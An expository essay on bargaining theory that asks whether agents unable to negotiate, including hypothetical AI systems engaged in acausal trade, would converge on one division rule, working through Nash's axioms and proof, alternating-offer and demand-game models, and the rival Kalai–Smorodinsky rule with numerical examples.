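# Is There One Rational Way to Divide Gains Between Agents Who Cannot Negotiate?

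## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by cooperating, but can cooperate in more than one way and disagree about which is best. A buyer and a seller have this problem when any price within some range would suit them both. So do a union and an employer, or two litigants who would each rather settle than go to court. Bargaining theory, which belongs to both economics and game theory, studies which agreement such parties reach and which they ought to reach. Much of it derives from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Nash tried to work out how much each should expect to get, and supposed that, being rational, they would agree to that outcome.

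Agents who cannot communicate must each work out alone which division of the gains the other will also choose. If they reach different answers, they may lose some or all of what they stood to gain. The question is whether there is one division that any two sufficiently capable agents would reach by reasoning alone.

### Utility and the set of possible deals

Bargaining theory describes outcomes by their utility, a number that represents how much an agent wants something, including a gamble. In Nash's example, Mr Smith may expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. If his preferences among such prospects are consistent, one can assign each prospect a number so that preferred prospects get higher numbers and a gamble's number is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers.

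Smith's preferences do not fully determine these numbers. If a utility function *u* represents them, so does *au + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures with different units and zeros. Each agent's unit and zero can be chosen separately, so a utility of 10 for one agent and 5 for another does not mean that the first is better off.

As an example throughout, suppose two agents, A and B, can divide one unit of a resource. If A's share is *x*, A gets utility *x* and B, who receives the rest, gets √(1 − *x*). If they fail to settle on a division, both get 0. B has diminishing returns, since a quarter of the resource already gives B half the utility of the whole. B would therefore be indifferent between a certain quarter and a 50% chance of the whole, while A would be indifferent between a certain quarter and a 25% chance of the whole.

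| A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The feasible set consists of all the utility pairs that the agents could jointly bring about, including by lottery. The disagreement point is the pair they get if there is no deal, here (0, 0). A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. Because lotteries are allowed, the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its boundary, which guarantees that it contains a best point on any continuous measure.

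Some feasible outcomes are wasteful, meaning that one agent could gain without the other losing. If A and B toss a coin for the whole resource, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Splitting the resource in half also gives A 0.5 but gives B 0.71. The outcomes that are not wasteful make up the Pareto frontier. In the example, the frontier is the curve on which B's utility equals √(1 − A's utility). Every division that uses up the whole resource lies on it, so avoiding waste rules out none of the rows in the table.

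Choosing among them requires a bargaining rule, which bargaining theorists also call a solution. A rule is a function that takes any feasible set and disagreement point and returns one outcome. It must cover every bargaining problem, and its only inputs are utilities. "Give each agent half of the resource" is therefore not a bargaining rule, because a feasible set contains only the utilities the agents could get from the resource and no information about the resource itself.

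### How agents who never meet could trade

Agents with no contact can still have gains to divide. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares how the resources are spent in both their locations. Every unit that either of them spends on Alice's aims adds 1 to Alice's utility. Bob's aims have diminishing returns in each location separately, so *y* units spent on them in one location add √(2*y*) to Bob's utility. If each spends only on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.2. Now suppose that, with nothing passing between them, Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's aims and Bob spends 1.5 units on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to 10.5 and Bob's to about 4.1.

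It is hard to see why either should do it. Bob's spending does not depend on Alice's, and Alice would do even better if she kept everything while Bob gave. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation. In one version with money, two players who both cooperate get $3 each, and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who both reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $3.

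Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning holds when the players think alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers two isolated players who know they are psychological twins. If one cooperates, that is strong evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Each player should defect according to causal decision theory, which bases choices only on what acts cause, but cooperate according to evidential decision theory, which bases them on what acts indicate.

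The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation on the basis of what he called superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason as you do will reach the same conclusion. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares this to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Similarly, if reasoning determines an answer to the dilemma, all rational players will find it. They can then ask which shared answer leaves each of them better off, and cooperate. Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, who played by telephone for real money. Five of the first seven whose answers the essay recounts defected, which suggests that even clever people may not find the argument obvious.

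Even a poor replica of a person may have some power to predict what that person will do, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners Dilemma*, so exact likeness is not necessary. Acausal trade drops the requirement of likeness altogether. *Acausal trade*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this literature began, describes two agents that each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can never affect each other. They may have quite different goals and designs. The bargain holds because each can predict whether the other will keep it. If one planned to back out at the last moment, the other would foresee this and never cooperate.

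Prediction of this kind could continue forever, since A's forecast of B includes B's forecast of A, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* points out that agents can avoid this regress by writing out arguments or proofs about each other instead of running nested simulations, because a proof can be finite where the simulations would not be. Programmers can already write two programs that read each other's source code and provably cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without checking whether they are copies, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

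These results concern idealised programs, and acausal trade between agents who cannot inspect each other at all remains speculative. Treutlein thinks that humans might manage cooperation based on similar reasoning, but that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. A convinced causal decision theorist will reject most of it. Agents that do have reason to cooperate must still decide how to divide the gains. Solving the prisoner's dilemma does not tell them how, because the dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, while Alice and Bob have a range of them. Alice could give 1 unit in return for 1.2, 1.5 or 2 of Bob's, and both would be better off than if they kept everything. Alice would like Bob's figure to be higher and Bob would like it to be lower. Ordinary traders settle on a figure through offers and counter-offers. Treutlein notes that the agents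 here have to select some compromise without bargaining, so each must choose a figure without communicating with the other.

### The demand game

Game theorists model this predicament with the demand game. The two agents simultaneously name the shares they want. If the shares are jointly feasible, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise, both get the disagreement point. In the running example, suppose A demands 0.6 of the resource and B demands 0.5. The demands total 1.1, so both get nothing. If A had demanded 0.4, the demands would have been compatible, but a tenth of the resource would have been wasted.

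The usual tool for predicting play in a game is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. It does not help much here, because every way of dividing the whole resource is an equilibrium. For example, if A demands 0.9 and B demands 0.1, A cannot gain by switching, since the deal collapses if A asks for more and A gets less by asking for less. The same is true of B. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to demand everything and get nothing, since neither can do better alone when the other leaves nothing. An agent who knows all this, and knows that the other knows it, still does not know what to demand.

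Mismatched demands do more damage in the demand game than in the trade it represents. If Alice and Bob have different divisions in mind, their deal doesn't collapse, but each does something that fits badly with what the other is doing. Treutlein describes each agent as maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where the weights express how much each party's interests count. He proves that if the agents' contributions add up and their options vary smoothly, agents who use different weights always miss the Pareto frontier, so some change in what they do would have left both better off. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* accordingly urges all the cooperating agents to maximise the same weighted sum. This advice is sound, but choosing the weights amounts to choosing the division, so the agents still have to work out how to divide the gains.

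### Three claims in one word

The problem of dividing gains without negotiation would be solved if there were a canonical rule, meaning a bargaining rule that every sufficiently capable agent would arrive at by reasoning alone. But people who call a rule canonical, or the natural one, may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The boldest claim is that rationality requires the rule, so an agent who divides the gains in some other way has made a mistake, much like an error in arithmetic. We can call this the requirement claim. Supporting it takes an argument from premises that no rational agent could reject. The best-known candidate is Nash's theorem, which derives a single rule from a few axioms. Anyone who relies on the theorem must also show that an agent who rejects one of those axioms is irrational and not merely unusual. An opponent only needs to produce one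 rival rule whose axioms are just as defensible.

The convergence claim is a prediction that capable agents would end up with the same rule, whether or not rationality requires it. Agents can converge without such a requirement, as drivers in one country do when they all keep to the same side of the road, though nobody thinks the other side is irrational. Capable agents could also miss a rationally required rule, if being good at most things does not make them good at finding it. Evidence for convergence would be agents with separate origins settling on the same rule, or a convincing model of why they would. Nash (1950) worked on something like such a model in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, deriving a solution first from axioms and then from a model of the negotiation itself. Models of negotiation are relevant, but they describe a process that silent agents do not go through, so applying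 their results to such agents takes a further argument. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts the prediction and sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on bargaining procedures similar enough to yield compatible demands.

The most modest claim, the best-guess claim, is that an agent who must choose now and knows little about the other should regard one rule as more likely than any alternative. To support it, one only has to show that the rule is simpler, better known or easier to find than its rivals. Even a rule with a 40 per cent probability could qualify.

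In the demand game, knowing which rule is most likely may do little to settle what an agent should demand. Suppose A thinks that B will demand 0.4 of the resource with probability 0.4, 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. B's most likely demand is 0.4, which would leave 0.6 for A. But a demand of 0.6 succeeds with probability only 0.4, so its expected utility is 0.24. Demanding 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.35, and demanding 0.4, which is compatible with anything B might do, has an expected utility of 0.4. A therefore does best to demand 0.4, even though B will most likely leave 0.6. The most likely rule is useful to agents who cannot communicate only when it is likely enough, and how likely it must be depends on the alternatives and on how much the agents lose from a mismatch.

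Treutlein's argument for the Nash rule is an argument for the best-guess claim. The rule selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. Treutlein concludes that it could be a Schelling point, an option that agents choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. The main reason given is that other reasoners would also find a simple rule with plausible axioms. Treutlein calls the argument informal, a judgement of psychological plausibility, and acknowledges that the rule may be prominent among economists partly because it was published first.

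On the other side, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, hold that reasonable parties can disagree about the principle itself. They consider companies or other principals that separately train AI systems to bargain for them, each according to its own idea of a fair outcome. They still think impartiality limits the disagreement. For example, they argue that no impartial standard would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10). Swapping the players in (15, 10) gives (10, 15), which is better for both than (1, 11). In a symmetric problem, where for every attainable pair (*a*, *b*) the pair (*b*, *a*) is also attainable, they find that all impartial standards select the same outcome, at least if the players can share a coin toss.

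The room for dispute lies in asymmetric problems, where the largest total, the best result for the worse-off party and the largest product can each favour a different outcome, and each has a respectable principle behind it. The running example is asymmetric because A and B can reach (0.75, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.75). When A's utility is 0.5, B's is at most 0.71.

Treutlein, an author of both works, can consistently think the Nash rule is the most likely single choice and still expect many reasonable agents to choose something else. But if Stastny and colleagues are right that the differences are reasonable, then the stronger claim that rationality requires one rule is false, and if capable agents converged anyway, something other than reason would have to explain it.

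## How do Nash's axioms single out one division?

The claim that rationality requires one particular division rests mainly on a theorem in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash listed properties, or axioms, that a rational agreement should have, and proved that only the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the agents' gains in utility, has them all.

### The four axioms

Economists now usually state four axioms, as Serrano does in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004). One of them, efficiency, requires the rule to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, since agents who could both do better have a reason to look for another division.

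Symmetry requires the rule to give the agents equal utilities whenever the problem is symmetric. Nash took this axiom to express equal bargaining skill. He later corrected himself, according to Binmore's *Social Contract II* (1988). Theorists still dispute whether rationality requires symmetry.

Scale invariance requires that the choice not depend on the units or zero point of either agent's utility. Nash did not list it separately, because his theory of utility already treats *u* and *au + b* as the same preferences. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter small objects such as a book and a knife. Under the Nash rule, Bill gives Jack four objects and gets three in return. This raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, for a product of 60. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by ten, the gains would be 12 and 50, and the same swap would still have the highest product.

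Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that if the rule picks an outcome from a feasible set, it still picks that outcome when other outcomes are removed and the disagreement point stays the same. Nash's defence is that two rational people who would settle on a certain bargain with everything available should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options. The promise leaves them with a smaller set but no new reason to change their minds. Crawford (2013), in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, finds IIA natural for one person's choices but less compelling for bargaining.

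### The proof

In the running example, where *x* is A's share, the product of the gains is *x*√(1 − *x*). It is highest where 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, which gives *x* = 2/3. A's utility is then about 0.667 and B's about 0.577, so the product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an equal split. B gets only a third of the resource because B has diminishing returns, and a third already provides 58% of the utility B would get from all of it.

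Only one feasible outcome can have the highest product. If two did, the outcome halfway between them would have a higher product, and it would be feasible because the set is convex. Nash showed that any rule obeying the axioms must choose this outcome, and the proof has four steps.

1. Change the units. Scale invariance allows us to set both disagreement utilities to 0 and choose units in which the product-maximising point is (1, 1). In the example, we multiply A's utility by 1.5 and B's by √3. If *u* and *v* are the new utilities, the frontier becomes *v* = √(3 − 2*u*), which passes through (1, 1).

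2. Show that no feasible outcome has a total above 2. Suppose one did. By convexity, the agents could also reach every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to that outcome. A small step along the line would raise the total above 2 while keeping the utilities nearly equal, so the product would rise above 1. But we chose the units so that 1 is the highest product. In the example one can check this directly, because (2 − *u*)² exceeds 3 − 2*u* by exactly (1 − *u*)², which is never negative.

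3. Solve a larger and easier problem. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains every feasible outcome that leaves neither agent worse off than disagreement. It is symmetric, so the rule must give the agents equal utilities. Efficiency puts the choice on the line where the utilities add up to 2. Only (1, 1) meets both requirements.

4. Return to the original problem. The original feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by IIA the rule must choose (1, 1) there too. Converting back to the old units gives *x* = 2/3.

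Nash himself used a large square with one side along the line in step 3. The square also encloses outcomes worse than disagreement, but the triangle is enough if we leave those out.

This proves that no other rule can satisfy all four axioms, and the Nash rule does satisfy them. It is efficient because any outcome better for both agents would have a higher product. In a symmetric problem, swapping the agents' utilities at the best point gives another best point, and since there is only one, the two utilities must be equal. Changing an agent's units multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. The outcome with the highest product in a large set still has the highest product in any smaller set that contains it.

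### What each axiom contributes

Each axiom excludes rules that the other three allow. Without efficiency, a rule could always return the disagreement point. Without scale invariance, it could equalise the agents' gains on a shared scale, as the egalitarian rule does. Without IIA, we could still solve the triangle but could not carry its solution over to the running example. Many rules satisfy the other three axioms, and Rachmilevitch calls such rules standard in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*.

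Binmore cites a result by the economist Alvin Roth that scale invariance and IIA, together with the mild condition that both agents gain something, already imply a weighted version of the Nash rule. This version raises each agent's gain to a power that represents the agent's bargaining strength, then multiplies the results. Efficiency follows without a separate axiom, and symmetry adds only that the powers are equal. In the running example, if B's power is twice A's, the weighted rule gives each of them half of the resource. Other powers can yield any division in which both get something.

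At the Nash outcome, a small transfer reduces one agent's gain by the same percentage as it increases the other's, which helps to explain why this outcome turns up in other theories. When A has two thirds of the resource, giving up 1% of A's utility raises B's by about 1%. At an equal split, a transfer that raised A's utility by 1% would lower B's by only about 0.5%. The product rises whenever one agent's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss, so it stops rising where the two are equal.

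### Deriving the rule from negotiation

An axiom can look natural and still be wrong, so Nash wanted a second argument for his solution. In the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which Serrano quotes, Nash took the agreement between his axioms and his model of negotiation as a sign that the solution applied more widely than either argument could show. What economists call the Nash program is the search for games whose equilibria match a bargaining rule. Theorists have since found several more ways to derive the Nash rule. If these derivations are independent of each other, their agreement is some evidence that other capable reasoners would also arrive at the rule.

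One of them is older than Nash's theorem and comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who in 1930 described bargaining as a series of concessions. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) examines his theory alongside Nash's. Suppose A demands 0.9 of the resource and B demands 0.5. If B gives in, A gets 0.4 more than it would by accepting B's offer. If neither gives in, A loses the 0.5 that B was offering, so A's ratio of possible gain to possible loss is 0.8. B's possible gain is 0.39 in utility and its possible loss is 0.32, a ratio of 1.24. Under Zeuthen's principle, the agent with the lower ratio concedes, which here is A. Comparing these ratios is equivalent to comparing the products of the two agents' utilities under each proposal. A's proposal has a product of 0.28 and B's has 0.35, and the agent whose proposal has the lower product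 always concedes. Because the Nash outcome has the highest product, it is the only proposal that an agent never has to give up.

It is less clear why the agent with the lower ratio should concede. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a short version in which agents with incompatible demands decide at the same time whether to concede or hold out. That game has three equilibria, and Harsanyi needed additional principles of rationality to justify the one Zeuthen's rule selects. Binmore considers the principle an obsolete assumption about psychology.

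Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model does not use such a principle. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They alternate until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1. Rubinstein allows only threats that an agent would want to carry out when the time came. The proposer therefore offers the other agent just enough that it would gain nothing by refusing.

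Let *a* be A's share when A proposes, and *b* A's share when B proposes. A is indifferent between accepting and waiting if *b* = δ*a*, and B is indifferent if √(1 − *a*) = δ√(1 − *b*). Solving these equations gives *a* = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). When δ is 0.9, A gets 0.70 as proposer and 0.63 as responder. When δ is 0.99, the figures are 0.670 and 0.663. As δ approaches 1 and delay matters less, both shares approach 2/3.

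The equations also show why. Each agent gets δ times as much when responding as when proposing, so the product of utilities is the same whichever agent proposes. As δ approaches 1, the two divisions move together along the frontier, and two points with equal products can only meet where the product is highest. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, establish the result for two kinds of pressure to agree, impatience and the risk that negotiations break down. Equally patient agents lose the same percentage of their gains from each delay, which is the balance that defines the Nash outcome. This makes the match with Nash's axioms, which Crawford calls a remarkable coincidence, look less remarkable.

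The result depends heavily on how delay hurts the agents. If B is twice as patient as A, the limit in the running example is an equal split, just as if B had twice the bargaining power. Binmore and colleagues describe further exceptions in their survey. If each round costs the agents a fixed sum rather than a fraction of the deal, the agent with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus. If two patient agents can divide a dollar only into whole cents, every division can be an equilibrium. The same is true of three agents even without that restriction, if δ is at least one half.

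Agents who cannot negotiate cannot pressure each other by waiting. They could each imagine how a negotiation would have gone and adopt its outcome, but they would have to imagine the same negotiation, including how patient each agent would be.

### Deriving the rule without offers

Nash's 1953 model fits their situation much better, because it is a version of the demand game. To choose among that game's many equilibria, Nash supposed that the agents are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. An agent who asks for a little more then gets more if the deal goes through, but also makes the deal more likely to fail.

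The added risk depends only on the total demanded, so it is the same for both agents. In equilibrium, each has raised its demand to the point where the extra utility balances the extra risk. This happens only if both have the same ratio of utility to marginal utility (the utility that a little more of the resource would add). For A, the ratio is A's share. For B, whose utility is the square root of its share, the ratio is twice that share. A must therefore demand twice as much as B, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 2/3 and 1/3. Every equilibrium with some chance of agreement converges on this Nash outcome.

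Binmore defends the assumption of slight uncertainty by arguing that nothing in life is certain. He worries more that the demand game lets agents commit themselves to their demands, which real negotiators often cannot do, since someone who announces a final offer can usually back down. Silent agents do not have this problem because neither learns the other's demand in time to revise its own.

The agents must share one estimate of the risk. If B thought a higher demand added only half as much risk as A thought, they would end up with an equal split. More importantly, an equilibrium assumes that each agent correctly anticipates the other's demand. Two strangers are likely to be far less sure of each other's demands than of the size of the resource, but Nash's model leaves out their uncertainty about demands.

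Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, addresses that uncertainty. He starts from a model by Dan Anbar and Ehud Kalai, in which each agent has a probability distribution over the other's demand and chooses its own best reply. Suppose A thinks that B is equally likely to demand any utility between 0 and 1. If A demands *x*, the deal goes through as long as B demands no more than √(1 − *x*), which has probability √(1 − *x*). A's expected utility is therefore *x*√(1 − *x*), which is the Nash product. The same reasoning leads B to maximise the product too, so their demands are exactly compatible even though neither was trying to match the other.

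This result depends on what the agents treat as equally likely. If A instead considers every *share* of the resource equally likely for B, A will demand a half. B will still demand a third, because A's utility equals A's share, and a sixth of the resource will go to waste. Ignorance of the other agent is not by itself a reason to choose one way of assigning the probabilities over another.

Nakayama tries to fill this gap with three conditions on how the agents form beliefs. The beliefs must lead to demands that exactly use up what is available, the resulting outcome must be the most probable one under those beliefs, and the beliefs must not change when the feasible set changes very slightly. He proves that the outcome is then the Nash outcome, and that the beliefs need to be evenly spread only near it. But the first condition assumes much of what agents who cannot negotiate need to achieve.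 Nakayama defends it by arguing that it would be irrational to assume beliefs that lead to waste. Yet both agents may want compatible beliefs and still not know which ones the other has adopted.

Terje Lensberg's 1988 theorem replaces IIA with an axiom of stability, or consistency, for groups of any size. Suppose three agents agree on a division, and one takes its agreed utility and leaves. If the other two apply the same rule to what remains, their shares should not change. The Nash rule passes this test because a division that maximizes the product of three gains also maximizes the product of any two with the third held fixed. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of the agents, stability implies the Nash rule. Someone who distrusts IIA may find this a better argument, since it concerns agents leaving with their agreed shares rather than unchosen options disappearing.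 But it keeps the other assumptions, and it restricts how two agents may divide gains only by treating their problem as part of problems with more agents.

### Prices, side payments and threats

The Nash outcome can also be derived by treating cooperation as trade. Suppose A's and B's utilities had a rate of exchange. In a satisfactory trade, the agents' gains should have equal value at that rate, and no other feasible outcome should have a higher total value. Only the Nash outcome has an exchange rate at which it meets both conditions.

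In the running example, an equal split fails the test. At that point on the frontier, B loses about 0.71 units of utility per unit A gains, and an equal split maximises total value only if A's units are converted into B's at this rate. A's gain is then worth 0.35 and B's is worth 0.71, so B has received more value than A. At *x* = 2/3, the rate is about 0.87 and both gains are worth 0.58. As Rachmilevitch recounts, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that is both utilitarian (it maximises the total) and egalitarian (it equalises the gains) on some scaling of the utilities. These are the same two conditions as in the argument from prices.

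The coco value starts from games where the agents can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when the $3 vendor goes to the beach and the other goes to the airport.

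To divide this money, Kalai and Kalai split the game into a cooperative part, in which each vendor receives half of their combined earnings, and a competitive part, in which one gains what the other loses. The name "coco" comes from these two parts. The best result in the cooperative part is worth $340 to each vendor. In the competitive part, both do best to choose the beach, where the more profitable vendor gains $100 and the other loses $100. The more profitable vendor's value is therefore $440 and the other's is $240, and the vendor at the beach pays the other $160. When agents can make binding agreements and pay each other in money that they value in the same linear way, all the major bargaining rules give the same division, so it is much less controversial than usual.

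Agents in different places usually have no such currency, but they can imagine one. They can pick any point on the Pareto frontier, use the rate of exchange there as the value of an imaginary currency, and calculate the coco value in it. If the coco value requires no payments, the point is an equilibrium. In a bargaining problem with a fixed disagreement point, only the Nash outcome is an equilibrium, because the coco value then gives the agents equal gains in the imaginary currency. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) develops a related decomposition for bargaining rules and derives the Nash rule from a coco axiom and scale invariance.

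The equilibrium in the imaginary currency connects to Harsanyi's 1963 generalisation of the Nash rule to games with any number of players. When players can transfer utility freely, his solution is a version of the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds to the groups it might join. In two-person bargaining problems, it is the Nash rule. An agent looking for a general theory of how to divide gains might find it a strong reason to favour the Nash rule that one solution includes both of these well-known ones as special cases. But the general theory also has less attractive features. It sets payoffs partly by what each group could threaten to do to everyone else, and Harsanyi held that games with more than two players can have several of these equilibria.

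### How independent are the routes?

The derivations use different mathematics and describe very different situations, but most assume that the agents are alike in some respect. This assumption plays the same role as Nash's symmetry axiom.

| Route to the Nash rule | Do the agents exchange offers? | How the agents are assumed to be alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms | No | Symmetry axiom |
| Zeuthen's concessions | Yes | The same test decides when each concedes |
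| Rubinstein's alternating offers | Yes | Equal patience, or a shared risk of breakdown |
| Nash's demand game with uncertainty | No | One shared estimate of the risk |
| Beliefs about demands | No | The same kind of belief about each other |
| Lensberg's stability | No | Equal treatment of the agents |
| Prices and the coco axiom | No | Equal gains at the rate of exchange |

Changing these assumptions usually leads to a weighted version of the Nash rule. It is enough for one agent to be more patient than the other or to estimate the risk as lower. The derivations give some support to multiplying the gains, but much less to weighting them equally.

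Scale invariance appears just as often. Lensberg, Shapley and the coco theory assume it outright. The models of negotiation get it automatically, because an agent who maximises its own expected utility acts the same way whatever units we measure it in. Binmore thinks a rule without scale invariance would be incoherent for the purposes of the Nash program. Someone who believes agents should compare their gains on a common scale has rejected a premise of nearly every route in the table, so the number of routes should not persuade them much.

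The agreement still gives the Nash rule some support, because only Nash's theorem uses IIA as an axiom and other models lead to the same rule without it. Binmore argues that IIA is best understood as a property of certain negotiation games. The agents' strategies can remain in equilibrium when we remove outcomes that those strategies do not produce. A critic of IIA still has to explain what is wrong with the other models.

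But theorists can also find games that lead to other rules. Serrano describes one by Hervé Moulin, in which players bid for the right to propose a division. If the other player rejects the proposal, it gets to make a final offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. This game yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Binmore finds the game's rules unnatural and asks who would organise it and make the players obey them. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to Rubinstein's game, which silent agents have nobody to organise either. Serrano also points out that a trivial game can produce any rule by giving the players the outcome the rule prescribes if they all agree to it, and something bad otherwise. Finding a game that leads to a rule is therefore weak evidence for that rule unless the game resembles the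 agents' actual situation.

The evidential cooperation that Treutlein studies comes much closer to that situation. He uses the dependency equilibrium, a set of joint beliefs under which every agent's choice has the best expected result given what that choice indicates about the others. If the agents would otherwise have played an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the Nash division qualifies, but so does every other outcome that improves on that equilibrium for everyone. Evidential reasoning can therefore justify keeping to the Nash division once the agents expect it, but it doesn't explain why they would expect it.

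### What a uniqueness theorem establishes

Nash proved that any bargaining rule that satisfies the four axioms must be the Nash rule, but his proof gives no reason to accept the axioms. An agent who follows another rule rejects at least one of them, and can do so without making an error in logic.

Nash's rule is also not the only one that a list of axioms uniquely determines. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept three of Nash's axioms, replaced IIA with a different condition, and proved that only their rule satisfies all four. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025) derived another rule from five axioms that they call classical and uncontroversial, without assuming scale invariance. For two agents, their rule first gives each half of the most it could get, then divides what remains so that both gain equally. In the running example, both agents start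 with a utility of 0.5 and gain about 0.118 more, so A gets 0.62 of the resource instead of 0.67. If A followed the Nash rule and B followed this one, A would demand 0.67 and B 0.38. These demands add up to 1.05, so both agents would get nothing in the demand game, even though each used a rule with its own uniqueness theorem.

Binmore defends the Nash rule as a prediction about negotiation, but he does not think it is a universal principle of rationality. The philosopher David Gauthier had asked whether rational bargaining has principles that hold in every context, as expected utility maximisation is supposed to. Binmore says it does not, because the bargaining problem has no determinate solution without a negotiation procedure. Serrano, however, thinks a rule's axioms support it better than any particular game can, since a small change in the game may change the result. On Binmore's view,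 agents who cannot negotiate can appeal to the Nash rule only as far as the demand game, with its shared uncertainty, describes their position. They would not need a procedure if Serrano is right, but they would still need a reason to prefer Nash's axioms to their rivals.

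## Are the rival axioms equally defensible?

Each of the main rivals to the Nash rule drops an assumption Nash made and gains another property in return. As Rachmilevitch notes, most theorists accept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Most of the criticism has been of IIA.

### Should options that nobody chose affect the result?

According to Thomson's *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022), Nash himself had some misgivings about IIA. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", because the usual name assumes that the removed options were irrelevant. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that removing options can favour one agent over the other, and that the choice should perhaps change when it does.

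The problem appears in the running example if B can use at most 36% of the resource, so that B's utility cannot exceed 0.6. The Nash rule still gives B a third of the resource, because B can use that much. But B now gets 96% of its maximum utility, while A gets 67% of its own. If B could use only a third of the resource, the Nash rule would give B its maximum utility, and only A would concede anything.

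The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to such changes because it gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain. In the original example, both agents could get at most 1, so the rule requires *x* = √(1 − *x*). A's share is then about 0.618, and both agents get about 62% of their best possible gain. When B's utility cannot exceed 0.6, equal fractions require √(1 − *x*) = 0.6*x*, and the outcome moves to about (0.781, 0.468).

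The rule does not violate IIA here, because the cap removed the outcome that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule had chosen. With a cap of 0.7, it does. The old outcome is still available, but the rule moves to (0.735, 0.515), so B loses a sixth of its utility because outcomes it was never going to get were removed. Defenders of IIA find this hard to justify. Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reply that those outcomes showed how much B stood to gain, and that B's claim is weaker without them.

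### Should better options ever hurt an agent?

The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is stronger when options are added than when they are removed. Take a new problem whose frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). It is symmetric, so the Nash rule and all its rivals give both agents 0.75. Now suppose new options expand the frontier, so that it runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then straight down to (1, 0). Whenever A gets more than 0, B can now get more than before. If A gets 0.75, for example, B can get up to 0.775 instead of 0.75.

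The Nash rule moves to (1, 0.7), where the product of the two gains is highest, so B's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though B's options have improved. B would have reason to hide or destroy the new options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both agents 0.769.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace IIA with individual monotonicity, which rules out B's loss. Suppose a problem changes so that the most one agent can get, at every level of the other's utility, rises or stays the same, while the other's maximum does not change. The axiom requires that the first agent not end up worse off. Their uniqueness proof is about as short as Nash's, but it adds options to a smaller symmetric problem instead of removing them from a larger one.

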